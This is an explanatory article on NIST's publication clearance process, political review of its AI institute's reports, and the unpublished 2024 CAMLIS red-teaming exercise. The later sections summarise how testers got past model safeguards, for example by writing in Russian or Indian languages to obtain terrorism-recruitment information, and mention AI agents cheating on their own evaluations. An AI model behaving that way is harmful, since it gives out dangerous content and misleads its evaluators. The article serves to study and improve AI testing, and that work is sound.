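# Political clearance and withheld publications of US government AI safety research

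## NIST, its AI institute and the documents they publish

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, is the US government's measurement and standards agency. Since late 2023 it has housed an institute that tests artificial intelligence (AI) systems and writes advice on how others should test them. Both work under presidential appointees. Since late 2024 some of their AI documents have stayed unpublished through a change of administration, and others have changed in wording or scope. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told the institute to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. The evidence about these cases ranges from official documents to anonymous sources, and it does not always show why officials acted.

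### A measurement agency with no power to enforce

Congress founded NIST in 1901 because American measurement lagged behind that of Britain and Germany, which hurt American industry (NIST, 2009). It was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988. Its work now ranges from atomic clocks to computer chips. *NIST*, a reference entry from the engineering society IEEE, describes the agency as non-regulatory, meaning that it does not police industries or impose mandatory standards. NIST therefore cannot fine an AI company or order a product off the market.

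NIST's influence depends on other people choosing to use what it publishes. Its *AISIC Member Perspectives*, a collection of statements from organisations that work with the agency on AI, includes some examples. The president of the chipmaker AMD wrote that the company had built its responsible-AI strategy on NIST's framework. California's chief information security officer wrote that the state meant to put the same framework into practice in serving its residents. These are polite statements from organisations joining a NIST project, so they are weak evidence of how closely anyone follows the guidance, but they show how a voluntary document can end up shaping a company's products or a state's purchases. If NIST leaves a risk out of its guidance, fewer people may think to check for it.

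NIST lists independence among its values, but it has far less legal independence than the Federal Reserve. Its director is also Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, a post the president fills with the Senate's consent. The Senate confirmed Arvind Raman, then dean of engineering at Purdue University, on 18 May 2026, according to WBIW's *Raman confirmed as U.S. undersecretary of commerce for standards and technology* (2026). Raman answers to the Commerce Secretary, who answers to the president. White House staff are outside that chain of command, but an appointee who wants to keep the president's confidence has good reason to listen to them.

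The institute has its own director, one level further down. Chris Fall took that job in April 2026 and resigned in July (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman then became acting head while the department looked for a successor, so one presidential appointee ran both the agency and the institute. A department official said that Fall's appointment had been interim from the start.

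### One institute, three names

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on 30 October 2023. The order led to the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the administration announced at a summit in Britain that autumn. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their release, and it planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

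When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order. The institute survived, though for some weeks its prospects looked poor. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) relayed press reports that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The reported cuts targeted probationary employees, who made up most of the institute's staff because it was so new. By then, the directors of NIST and the institute had both announced their departures.

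The new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. NIST (2025) told its staff and partners that Lutnick was acting under Trump's direction and that the centre would stay inside NIST. Describing the idea at an awards ceremony a week earlier, Lutnick had said that companies want somewhere to ask whether a model is safe, and that the government would support voluntary testing without regulating. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reprinted his remarks. Some supporters of AI safety work were relieved. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie called the change a continuation of the institute's core mission.

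That reading is fair for testing, but the institute's stated purpose did change. In 2024 it was to advance "the science of AI safety". The institute's current home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists tasks that include evaluating models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and comparing American systems with those of adversaries. The tasks also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which gives the institute a stake in how its findings look abroad.

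On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI), as The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced, and the institute took its newest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, advised clients that the order changed federal vocabulary but not which technologies federal law covers. Below, "AI" therefore means what officials now call "SI", except in official titles, and "the institute" means this one unit under any of its names.

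### Terms of the trade

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. For example, a red teamer might try to talk a chatbot into giving out someone's private data. NIST organised a red-teaming exercise in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security, but the report on it was never published. Red teaming is better at showing that a failure is possible than at showing how often it would occur in ordinary use, since red teamers are trying to cause it.

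A model evaluation is a report on what a particular AI model can do or how safe it is, such as the institute's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. An evaluation can embarrass a named company or upset a trade negotiation, which general guidance on testing models, such as guidance on statistics, seldom does.

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST issued in January 2023, is the voluntary framework that AMD and California had in mind. It divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that followed it would decide who is responsible for its diagnostic software (govern), identify where the software could harm patients (map), test for those harms (measure) and act on the results (manage).

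The framework is general by design, so NIST writes "profiles" that apply it to particular technologies or settings. NIST AI 600-1, published in July 2024, is the profile for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It lists 12 categories of risk, including "confabulation", the confident statement of false information.

In February 2024 NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations that work with it on AI measurement. The consortium grew to more than 280 members, according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk. Its members have included Amazon, Carnegie Mellon University, the Cleveland Clinic and METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) gives its new focus as measurement, innovation and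 adoption. The consortium's six task groups cover subjects including evaluation methods, documentation for AI systems, and chemical and biological security.

Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract that sets out what the member and NIST will work on. NIST also signs CRADAs with single partners, and the institute has one with the non-profit OpenMined. The partner may contribute money, staff or equipment. Whoever drafts the contract has a say in what gets studied, before there is a result to publish or withhold.

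### What NIST and the institute publish

Some documents are much easier to bury than others, because the outside world knows about them at different stages.

Of the documents NIST publishes, public drafts are the most exposed to public view. NIST posts the text, invites comments and then revises it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced one such draft on 24 November 2026, on measuring how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. NIST is taking comments for 90 days, until 22 February 2027. Anyone can save a copy of the draft, so if the final version drops a chapter or never appears, readers can still see what the draft contained.

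Final guidance, such as NIST AI 600-1, is the version NIST endorses and expects people to use. It has the most influence on companies and state governments, and it comes closest to policy, because advice on which risks deserve attention involves judgement as well as measurement. The same numbered series also includes research reports, which contain more analysis and fewer recommendations. NIST AI 800-4, for example, summarises findings from workshops and published studies on monitoring AI systems already in use.

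NIST pays outside firms or grant holders to produce contractor reports. The research organisation RTI International wrote one in 2004 on what incompatible software costs the American building industry. NIST decides whether to publish such a report under its name, but if it withholds one, the people outside government who wrote it still know what it contains.

A model evaluation may have hardly any readers. The institute can test a model, write up the result and pass it to other agencies without the public learning that the test took place. Agencies can still use such a report. The institute has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation in government purchasing. Officials may therefore lose nothing when the institute doesn't publish an evaluation, but companies, researchers and members of the public who wanted to know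 how the model did can't find out.

The institute also runs a research blog, where it can describe findings more quickly and less formally than in a numbered report. One post is about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) cheating on the tests meant to measure them. If a planned post never appeared, people outside the institute probably wouldn't notice.

### Why a document may stay unpublished

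Sometimes a report is poor because the sample was too small, for example, or its conclusions went beyond what the tests could support. Such faults are easy to commit in AI evaluation, which is a young field. NIST AI 800-3 argues that evaluators of language models should state which statistical model they are relying on, which suggests that some do not. A reviewer who sends a report back for these faults helps the agency.

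Other work is sound but is classified or would be dangerous to release. A detailed account of how a model helped a tester plan a chemical attack could help a reader plan one. The institute is responsible for unclassified evaluations, but it works with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, and a harmless finding may depend on a method they want to protect. Officials can often address these concerns by cutting the sensitive pages and publishing the rest, so the concerns are a stronger reason to shorten a report than to withhold it.

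Company secrets are a third ground for withholding, and NIST has written rules for them. Under a CRADA, NIST may protect a partner's proprietary information, and information that the project itself generates, from disclosure for up to five years. NIST prefers to publish, but according to its published answers to prospective partners, it may delay research results for up to one year if the lead NIST scientist thinks it appropriate. In extraordinary cases, it may extend the delay to five years with a laboratory director's approval. A result from late 2024 that NIST held for the full term could lawfully remain unpublished until late 2029. This ground is much weaker for a model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download, because the institute can test it without the developer's cooperation.

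Finally, a document may be politically unwelcome. It may use terms the administration has disowned, dwell on a risk the administration thinks is exaggerated, or reflect badly on a company or a country at an awkward moment. In political review, appointed officials check documents for conflicts with the administration's policy. This is not improper in itself. Voters elect a president partly to set policy, and guidance on which harms companies should worry about is close enough to policy that a new administration can reasonably want to revise it. Revising a measurement is much harder to justify, because whether a model gave dangerous answers in a test doesn't depend on which party is in power.

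Outsiders can't tell the four reasons apart, because in each case they see only that an expected document has not appeared. A public draft has a closing date for comments, but an unannounced evaluation has no public schedule, so outsiders can't tell whether it is late. More than one reason can also apply to the same report. If a report has both real statistical faults and an unwelcome conclusion, an official who dislikes the conclusion can ask for another round of analysis without mentioning that objection. Delays can also be unintentional. In early 2025 NIST had no permanent director and expected to lose staff, and a report can stall because the person managing it has left.

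The people who know why a document wasn't published are mostly government employees, who risk their jobs by giving the reason under their own names, or company partners, who may have agreed in writing not to talk. Those who do speak, often anonymously, may know only their own part of the process. A contractor may know that the agency stopped responding, but not who made the decision. To tell which of the four reasons applies, an outsider usually also needs a written instruction, a dated draft, or a comparison with similar documents that were published. It also helps to know whose approval the missing document still needed.

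## How a NIST report is cleared for publication

Before NIST publishes a report by its own staff, the author's managers, other scientists and an editorial board must approve it. Most of them are career employees, who keep their jobs when a new president takes office. The political appointees above them can stop a report at several points, often without writing anything down.

NIST's main rule for clearing publications is the order *Review of Fundamental Research Communications* (O 1801.00), which it keeps on its internal website. NIST (2020) tells authors who publish in its numbered series to follow that order, and other documents describe most of the steps. Some details may have changed recently. *Evaluating the Impact of Changes to the Internal Publication Review Policy* (Fung, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey designed to find out what NIST staff thought of a revision to the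 policy.

### Review inside NIST

The manuscript moves through the NIST Publications System, an internal website that tracks who has it. According to NIST, five people typically read it: the author's group leader, two technical reviewers, the division chief and a "sponsor" from the Editorial Review Board. The board's chair then makes a quick final check and approves the manuscript for release.

*NISTIR 8413* (Kerman and Moody 2022), a set of internal emails that NIST released under the Freedom of Information Act, includes the instructions that reviewers receive. The group leader checks that the paper is ready for others to read. The technical reviewers concentrate on the science, the division chief reads for both quality and compliance with policy, and the sponsor reads mainly for policy. A reviewer can approve the manuscript, approve it with suggested changes or return it for mandatory changes.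 Authors can ignore suggestions, and Dustin Moody, who co-wrote the report under review, ignored some. After mandatory changes, the manuscript goes back to the reviewer for approval, so a reviewer could delay a paper for some time by repeatedly requiring changes.

Much of the "policy" here consists of internal rules, such as requirements that authors state the uncertainty of their measurements and use metric units. A rule that matters more for AI is that NIST evaluates commercial products only under a formal agreement and asks authors to avoid product names where they can. Many model evaluations are about a named commercial product. The rule doesn't prevent such work, since NIST evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it would give a reviewer who wanted to send an evaluation back a respectable reason to do so.

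NIST has described its editorial boards as standing committees that answer to its director. When a board formally rejects a paper, it must recommend changes that would lead to approval.

### From approval to the website

After the board approves a report, the author receives a memo with the report's permanent identifier, makes the last corrections and sends the files to NIST's research library for publication, according to NIST's instructions for authors. The published version includes a short publication history. *NIST Scientific Integrity Program* (Andrews and Zwolak, 2024), for example, gives 20 March 2024 as the date of board approval. Readers can use this date to work out how long after approval a report was published, but they have no such date for reports that haven't been published, such as the unpublished 2024 report.

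Board approval doesn't guarantee release. The 2022 emails concern NIST's *Status Report on the Third Round* (2022), which covers its search for encryption methods that could withstand quantum computers. The report was submitted on 4 March 2022 and reached the board's chair 25 days later. Sara Kerman, who was helping to arrange publication, expected the chair to approve it the next day, but wrote that NIST would not publish "until we get the lawyer green light". In late June, Moody (2022), in *Round 3 algorithm announcement*, told a public mailing list that technical issues were not delaying the announcement of the results. Moody wrote that the remaining legal and procedural steps were "out of our hands". NIST published the report on 5 July, fourteen weeks after it had reached the chair. Nothing in the emails suggests a political motive.

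NIST's public account of the clearance process doesn't include a separate security review. Reviewers have to catch classified or restricted material during the regular review, and an author who includes such material loses some of the Commerce Department's protections for research.

NIST often publishes guidance as a public draft before clearing a final version, and some drafts stay drafts for a long time. On 2 March 2026, NIST still listed the second draft of NIST AI 800-1, its guidance on managing the misuse of powerful AI models, among its current drafts. That is weak evidence that anyone blocked the guidance, because NIST doesn't keep the list up to date, and it also included the superseded first draft from 2024.

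### Research or official communication?

NIST staff must also follow the Commerce Department's order DAO 219-1, *Public Communications* (2008). Under the order, an appointee's power over a document depends heavily on whether the document counts as research.

A "fundamental research communication" presents basic or applied research of the kind that scientists ordinarily publish. It cannot contain information that is classified, proprietary or restricted by federal statute. The head of NIST or a designee must approve it, and that decision may not depend on the "policy, budget, or management implications of the research". NIST handles this approval through its editorial review and does not need approval from the department's public affairs office.

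An "official communication" is almost anything else that employees write for the public as part of their work, including every news release. The head of NIST or a designee approves these as well, but the order does not forbid the approver to consider policy. If the subject is controversial or likely to interest the press, the text should also go to public affairs staff for approval. The department's Office of Public Affairs, which is part of the Commerce Secretary's office, decides on nationwide release or designates someone to do so. Public affairs staff may help with style and presentation and can withhold approval, but they may not alter the science.

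A research paper that "also includes matters of policy" is no longer a research communication. For example, an evaluation which found that a Chinese model failed most of its security tests would be research. If the authors added a paragraph advising federal agencies not to buy the model, the whole document would arguably become official, and the Secretary's office would have a say in its release. The authors would do better to put the advice in a separate document. Their immediate supervisor decides which category applies, consulting the head of NIST or a designee if the answer isn't obvious, and the authors can appeal.

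Guidance such as NIST AI 600-1 is harder to classify because it mixes research with advice that is close to policy. NIST tells anyone writing a numbered publication, including guidance, to follow its order on reviewing research. An appointee could probably still argue that a particular piece of guidance was an official communication and needed the agreement of the Secretary's office.

Whether NIST must clear a report it produces with contractors depends on who wrote it. A manuscript with a NIST co-author needs the editorial board's approval. NIST does not review publications whose authors all work elsewhere, such as a grant holder's journal article. But if NIST issues a contractor's report in its own series, the report must pass internal clearance and should carry a disclaimer that it does not represent NIST's official position. Outside co-authors cannot access the Publications System, which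 is behind NIST's firewall, so NIST tells them to ask their NIST colleague how a review is going. If that colleague leaves the agency, the outside co-authors may stop getting updates.

The Department of Commerce does not seem to have amended DAO 219-1 since 30 April 2008. *Department Administrative Orders*, the department's list of its directives, gave that date in December 2020, and the 2008 text was still on its website in December 2025. The order is about fifteen years older than the institute and has no category for evaluations of AI models.

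An even older order, the Department of Commerce's *Publications and Audiovisuals Control System* (1988), may also apply. It requires a public affairs officer to certify that a publication does not conflict with the department's policies or objectives. A committee then advises the department's director of public affairs, who approves or rejects the publication, and any rejection must include a written explanation. The order exempts research and development reports produced under research contracts. It is mostly about printing, so officials may not apply it to a report that exists only online, but NIST's *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024) still lists it among related rules.

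### Where an appointee can act

| Stage | What an appointed official can do | What record remains |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of category | The head of NIST can favour "official" when a supervisor asks for advice | A decision that the author can appeal |
| Review inside NIST | The head of NIST can press managers for changes or further analysis | Comments and revised versions, though perhaps not who asked for them |
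| Final approval | The head of NIST can refuse, or take the decision back from a designee and leave it unmade | A refusal, or only a file that has stopped moving |
| Legal check | Senior department lawyers can ask for changes or more time | Emails and legal advice, which the government can often keep secret |
| Public affairs | The Secretary's office can refuse an official communication or not reply; it can also decline to issue a news release about research | Perhaps only emails |
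| White House review | Officials can ask for changes or hold the document | Varies; the public may learn only that NIST is waiting |

The head of NIST has the most authority over clearance, because DAO 219-1 gives that person the power of approval and allows a designee to exercise it. Arvind Raman held that power while also acting as head of the institute, where he oversaw the staff who wrote the evaluations.

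An official who wants to keep a finding quiet would do better to act before the report's release, because withdrawing it afterward is much more conspicuous. NIST's procedure for a withdrawn report is to add a cover page giving the reason and usually to leave the report at the same web address. NIST can remove a report altogether, but readers may already have saved copies.

### Delay as a form of refusal

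DAO 219-1 calls for approval of official reports "in a timely manner" but sets no number of days. NIST's scientific integrity rules forbid "unreasonable delay", also without a number. DAO 219-1 does set a deadline for what employees write in their own time, such as a private essay about AI testing. The department must finish checking that work within fourteen days, with no exceptions.

The right of appeal also does little for an author who has received no decision. An author has 45 days from a decision to appeal in writing, and must identify the decision and the person who made it. An author who asks for the reason must get it within two business days, and the ruling should follow about as quickly. These deadlines are short, but they all depend on someone having made a decision. If the report sits in a queue, the author has no refusal to identify and no date from which to count the 45 days.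 An author could argue that several months of silence amount to a refusal, but the order doesn't say how long that takes.

When an author can appeal, the document's category also determines who hears the appeal. A senior career employee at NIST hears appeals over research. If the head of NIST has refused to clear an official communication, the appeal goes to the Deputy Secretary of Commerce, who is also an appointee, or to someone the Deputy Secretary chooses.

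Government records contain some evidence of delays. The Publications System shows which reviewer has a manuscript, and the public can request emails under the Freedom of Information Act. The 2022 emails give exact dates and show that lawyers still had to approve the report. NIST blacked out some passages under an exemption that covers internal deliberations and legal advice, where the reasons for a delay are most likely to appear.

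Delay makes some documents less useful than others. Advice on statistics is still useful a year later, but an evaluation of an AI model may be mostly of historical interest once the developer has replaced the model.

### Review by the White House

The White House can add its own review, though it is not part of NIST's normal clearance process. The best-documented example is the fifth revision of SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for government computer systems.

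On 31 March 2017, ten weeks after Trump's first inauguration, NIST announced that it had missed the planned release of a draft of the revision because the text was "still undergoing internal review" (NIST 2017). It hoped to publish in "the very near future", but the draft appeared on 15 August, twenty weeks late. "Internal review" could mean many things, and the timing alone is poor evidence that the new administration caused the delay.

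The cause of the next delay is clearer. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, began reviewing the next draft in January 2019. In C4ISRNET's *Many government cybersecurity how-to manuals are delayed* (2019), Ron Ross of NIST complained that the wait was holding up six other publications. Federal News Network's *OMB’s regulatory review is creating a backlog of cyber standards* reported that the review had lasted nine months and was still under way. OIRA helps oversee federal privacy requirements, but Ross said that less than 2% of the document concerned privacy. NIST (2020) dates the draft's release to 16 March 2020, about fourteen months after the review began, and the final version to that September.

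Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA under George W. Bush, told Federal News Network that such a long review meant that agencies disagreed, and that they could have legitimate reasons for wanting a say. She also thought it unusual for an agency to discuss such a delay in public. Inside Defense found a notice on NIST's website that a related publication was on hold until OIRA had finished its review. Outsiders still didn't know what the disagreement was about.

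Federal agencies have to follow the controls in SP 800-53, so the budget office had an obvious interest in them. It has a weaker claim to review voluntary AI guidance or test results. But White House officials can influence a document without a formal review by calling the Commerce Secretary. The reported June 2026 instruction to stop publishing model evaluations also came from outside NIST's review process.

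An executive order can delay documents it doesn't mention. When Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, NIST staff had to reconsider any unfinished report that cited the order as its purpose. After the September 2026 order on the term "super intelligence", authors with manuscripts in review presumably had to change their wording, as NIST did in its November draft on "SI-driven uplift". Replacing a term is quick, but it reopens a text that reviewers had already approved, and someone may use the opportunity to ask for other changes.

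### An evaluation finished ten weeks before an inauguration

Suppose the institute finishes an evaluation of an AI model ten weeks before a new president takes office. The evaluation contains no policy advice, so it counts as research, and nobody wants to stop its publication. All the times in this example are assumptions, not NIST averages.

| Step | Assumed time | Time left before the inauguration |
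|---|---|---|
| Group leader reads the manuscript | 1 week | 9 weeks |
| Two technical reviewers read it at the same time | 2 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Authors revise it | 1 week | 6 weeks |
| Division chief reads it | 1 week | 5 weeks |
| Board sponsor and chair approve it | 1 week | 4 weeks |
| Lawyers check it | 1 week | 3 weeks |
| Authors and library prepare the final files | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| Staff are away for Thanksgiving and Christmas | 1 week | 1 week |

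On this timeline, the institute publishes the evaluation a week before the inauguration. The scientific review is slower than it was for the 2022 encryption report, but the legal review is much faster. If the legal review took even half of the fourteen weeks that the encryption report spent waiting, the evaluation would come out after the inauguration.

An ordinary setback could have the same effect. A technical reviewer might find the sample too small and insist on more tests. If the authors need a week to run them and the reviewer needs another week to read the results, this adds two weeks to the review. An appointee could cause the same delay by asking for the same tests, or by leaving an email unanswered over Christmas.

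New guidance would be even less likely to become final in time. A 90-day comment period, like the one for the November 2026 draft on uplift, is longer than the entire ten weeks. The outgoing administration could at most publish a draft, and the next administration would decide what to do with the comments.

Once the new president takes office, an acting official may be running NIST and may not want to release an awkward finding before the new Commerce Secretary has settled in. The report's template may also need updating, since it includes the current Secretary's name. The new officials reasonably ask for a few weeks to read what they have inherited. DAO 219-1 doesn't allow them to reject the evaluation over its policy implications, but if they wait until the developer has released a new model, they can truthfully say that the results are out of date.

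## What the 2024 red-teaming exercise did and found

In October 2024, testers at CAMLIS, a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, spent two days trying to make four AI systems misbehave and found 139 ways to do it. They also tried using NIST AI 600-1, NIST's profile of generative AI risks, to guide the testing, and found some of its categories too vague. NIST never published the finished report on the exercise.

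The organisers, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), describe the exercise's design in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. They recommend the exercise as a model for other governments, so they had a reason to present it favourably. The figure of 139 comes from The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises an August 2025 WIRED story. In *unofficial publication* (2025), a post on a Williams College website, one of the testers calls the missing document "the report we wrote", which suggests that the testers helped to write it.

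### How the organisers chose the testers

NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI systems. According to Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024), anyone in the United States could sign up for an online qualifying round until 9 September 2024, and companies could offer their products for testing. Kennedy and colleagues add that testers had to be at least eighteen. The organisers wanted lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as programmers, because they thought AI companies' own red teams were too alike and missed harms that others would notice.

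The organisers enrolled 457 people. The Williams tester, in *Red Teaming 2*, remembered more than 500, but the organisers presumably had the enrolment list.

The qualifying round was part of the pilot of NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Testers attacked three language models in three scenarios, none of which looks very dangerous. They tried to make a chatbot give away the plot of a television series, suggest recipes containing ingredients the user couldn't eat, or give false travel information, such as directions for driving from San Diego to Honolulu.

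NIST (2025) explains that the television plots represented private or dangerous information, the recipes represented harms from tailoring answers to a user (including bias), and the travel advice represented confident false statements in general. Because spoilers are harmless, NIST could safely ask hundreds of strangers to extract them. But developers train their models much harder to withhold weapons advice than to withhold spoilers, so a tester who extracted a spoiler showed some skill at persuading a model, but not that the model would reveal anything more harmful.

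Assessors then had to decide which attacks had worked. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces the term "red teaming" to cybersecurity and the military. In cybersecurity, success is often obvious because an intruder either reads the password file or doesn't, but a chatbot's answer usually needs more interpretation. NIST therefore wrote "test packets", which its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) defines as descriptions of unsafe behaviour for a particular application and task. Its *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation* told testers to study these descriptions before they started and said that assessors would judge the results against them.

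An application could fail by releasing information it was supposed to withhold or by withholding information it was supposed to release. A chatbot that refused to discuss television at all would therefore have failed the television scenario, even though it gave away no plots. This rule is sensible because a company can make almost any chatbot harmless if the chatbot doesn't have to be useful.

The judging was difficult even with written limits. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organisations submitted seven applications to the whole pilot, which also included scripted prompts and ordinary use. NIST's annotators reviewed 508 conversations, often with more than one person judging the same conversation. They made 741 judgements on whether an application had broken its limits, answering yes 185 times and no 445 times. The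 other 111 times (15%), they couldn't tell, although NIST had designed the tasks to be simple.

NIST also published a smaller set of judgements that it calls "calibrated", with 49 violations and 218 non-violations. Violations make up 29% of the decided cases in the larger set and 18% in the calibrated one. The gap suggests that the violation rate can depend a good deal on how the judging was done. It doesn't prove that the annotators were at first too strict, because the two sets may not cover the same conversations.

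### Two days in Arlington

The organisers picked the CAMLIS team from the 30 highest scorers, roughly the top 7% of those enrolled. The Decoder reports about 40 participants but also mentions that company representatives were present, so its figure may include people who weren't testing.

CAMLIS ran from 24 to 26 October. Kennedy and colleagues describe the government partner for this stage only as "undisclosed", although Axios had named NIST fourteen months earlier. The Decoder also identifies the event as part of NIST's ARIA programme. The Williams tester talked at CAMLIS with staff from NIST, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House science office, so the exercise was known within the government.

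The companies had applied to have their systems tested, and the organisers judged the applications against set criteria. Axios reported that the products had to be useful for office work, such as coding or automating a process, and that the companies had to accept testing for a variety of problems. The Decoder names the four systems:

- Llama, Meta's openly available language model
- Anote, a platform for building AI models
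- a video generator from Synthesia that produces talking avatars
- a security system from Robust Intelligence, which now belongs to Cisco

These are very different products, and they can fail in different ways. A language model can give a dangerous answer, an avatar generator can produce a video of a convincing person telling lies, and a security system can let through something it should have stopped. At least one of the four answered questions by searching a collection of documents, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An office might use such a system to answer employees' questions about company policy. If the collection also includes personnel files, the system can leak them even if its underlying model hasn't memorised anything private.

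The testers worked in two teams, through an interface built for the exercise. They tried to make each system produce outputs or behaviour that fell under six risk categories from a published list, then assessed how useful the list had been for each category. The list was almost certainly the one in NIST AI 600-1, because Kennedy and colleagues give the use and assessment of that document as one of the event's two objectives. That list has 12 categories, so the exercise left out half of them.

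Kennedy and colleagues don't explain who decided whether an attack at CAMLIS had succeeded. The qualifying round had test packets for three narrow tasks. At CAMLIS the testers worked with much broader categories and four dissimilar products, so it would have been harder to list in advance everything that counted as a failure.

Many of the attacks needed no programming. The Williams tester, who has a doctorate in the humanities, found that plain language was often enough to get around a system's protections, and that rhetorical skill helped. This is some evidence for the organisers' view that a red team should include more than security engineers, although it comes from one person who did well in the contest.

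### The 139 successful attacks

In examples reported by The Decoder, Llama gave out information about joining terrorist groups when testers wrote in Russian or in one of three Indian languages, and other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. The testing also covered the spread of disinformation and unhealthy emotional bonds between people and AI tools.

The language failure is probably the most useful of these findings to a company, because it suggests a specific check. A company that tests its product only in English could miss the failure completely, and might then release the product in India based on its English results. NIST AI 600-1 had already listed differences in performance between languages as a risk in July 2024, but the exercise supplied a concrete case, in a widely available model, where the difference affected safety.

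Late in 2024, Humane Intelligence tested languages more systematically in a separate exercise with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The exercise tested for bias across nine countries and languages, and the organisers say it produced data for new tests. The CAMLIS exercise could show that a protection failed in a particular language, but the Singapore design was better suited to studying how such problems vary between countries.

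The Decoder doesn't break down the 139 failures by system or risk category, so the total can't be used to rank the four products. Even a breakdown wouldn't support a very good ranking, because if the testers spent most of their time on the system they found most interesting, it would have the most failures.

The total also depends on what counts as a separate method. If a tester gets the same forbidden answer by asking the same question in four languages, one person might record a single weakness in how the model handles languages other than English, while another might record four successful attacks. The methods themselves matter more to a developer than their number, because fixing one underlying weakness might remove a dozen entries from the list.

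Red teams elsewhere have the same difficulty. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a lack of agreement in the field on the scope and structure of such exercises and on how to assess their results. *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, from the industry group Tech Coalition, warns that a higher number of harmful outputs may only mean that a company has tested more thoroughly. Technology companies have an interest in that argument, but it is correct, because if companies were judged by the number of failures they disclosed, they could most easily improve their standing by no longer testing.

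### Which categories were hard to use

According to The Decoder, testers found some of the categories in NIST AI 600-1 too loosely defined to be useful in practice. The Decoder doesn't say which ones, but the profile's wording gives some idea of what probably caused the problem.

NIST named each of its 12 risks after its outcome, its object or its source, according to the profile's text, which Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance* reprints in shortened form. A tester can see "confabulation" on the screen. "Environmental impacts" come largely from the electricity and other resources used to train and run a model, which nobody can measure by talking to a chatbot. "Value chain and component integration" includes poor vetting of suppliers, which an auditor would investigate by reading contracts. The last two categories make sense in a list of risks for a company, but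 they are of little use to a red teamer who has two days and can only type prompts.

The categories also overlap. The table applies NIST's definitions to failures that The Decoder describes. This is an interpretation, and the testers may have sorted the failures differently.

| Failure | Most obvious category | Another category that could apply |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives information about joining a terrorist group, but only in some languages | Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Harmful bias or homogenisation, which includes differences in performance between languages |
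| A system discloses personal data | Data privacy | Information security, if the tester extracted the data by attacking the system |
| A system helps with a cyberattack | Information security | Dangerous, violent or hateful content, which includes recommendations to do illegal things |

Overlap between categories can affect how a company handles a failure. The company may send the terrorism answer to the people who maintain its content filters if a tester files it under dangerous content, or to the people who collect training data in other languages if the tester files it under bias. Either team could reasonably close the case after fixing its own part. A company that adds up failures by category also has to decide whether to count this one twice.

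Companies can work with some overlap between categories, and NIST plainly expected it, since its text on dangerous content refers readers to several other categories. Vague definitions are a bigger problem. When a definition doesn't settle whether a particular answer is a failure, two companies can test the same product under the same heading and get opposite results while both truthfully claiming to have used NIST's profile, so a customer comparing the results would learn very little.

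### A worked example: people and their AI tools

NIST's category "human-AI configuration" covers arrangements or interactions that lead people to treat an AI system as if it were human, trust it too much, avoid it without good reason or become emotionally entangled with it. The emotional bonds that The Decoder mentions would belong in this category.

Suppose a company wants to test an assistant that helps new employees settle in and appears on screen as a friendly avatar. A red teamer pretends to be a lonely employee and chats with it for twenty minutes. The assistant then says it enjoys their conversations and hopes the employee will come back soon.

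One reviewer marks this as a failure because the remark encourages a lonely person to become attached to software. Another marks it as a pass because NIST's definition concerns something that happens to a person, and nothing happened to this person, who was acting. Both readings are defensible. To find out whether employees become attached, the company would have to follow real users for weeks or months, which red teamers can't do during an exercise.

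The definition also covers both relying on the assistant too much and relying on it too little. If the company adds a warning to every answer to discourage over-reliance, some employees might stop using the assistant even for questions it answers well. NIST lists this "algorithmic aversion" in the same category as over-reliance. Unless the company decides how much reliance is right for each kind of question, a reviewer can fault the assistant with or without the warnings.

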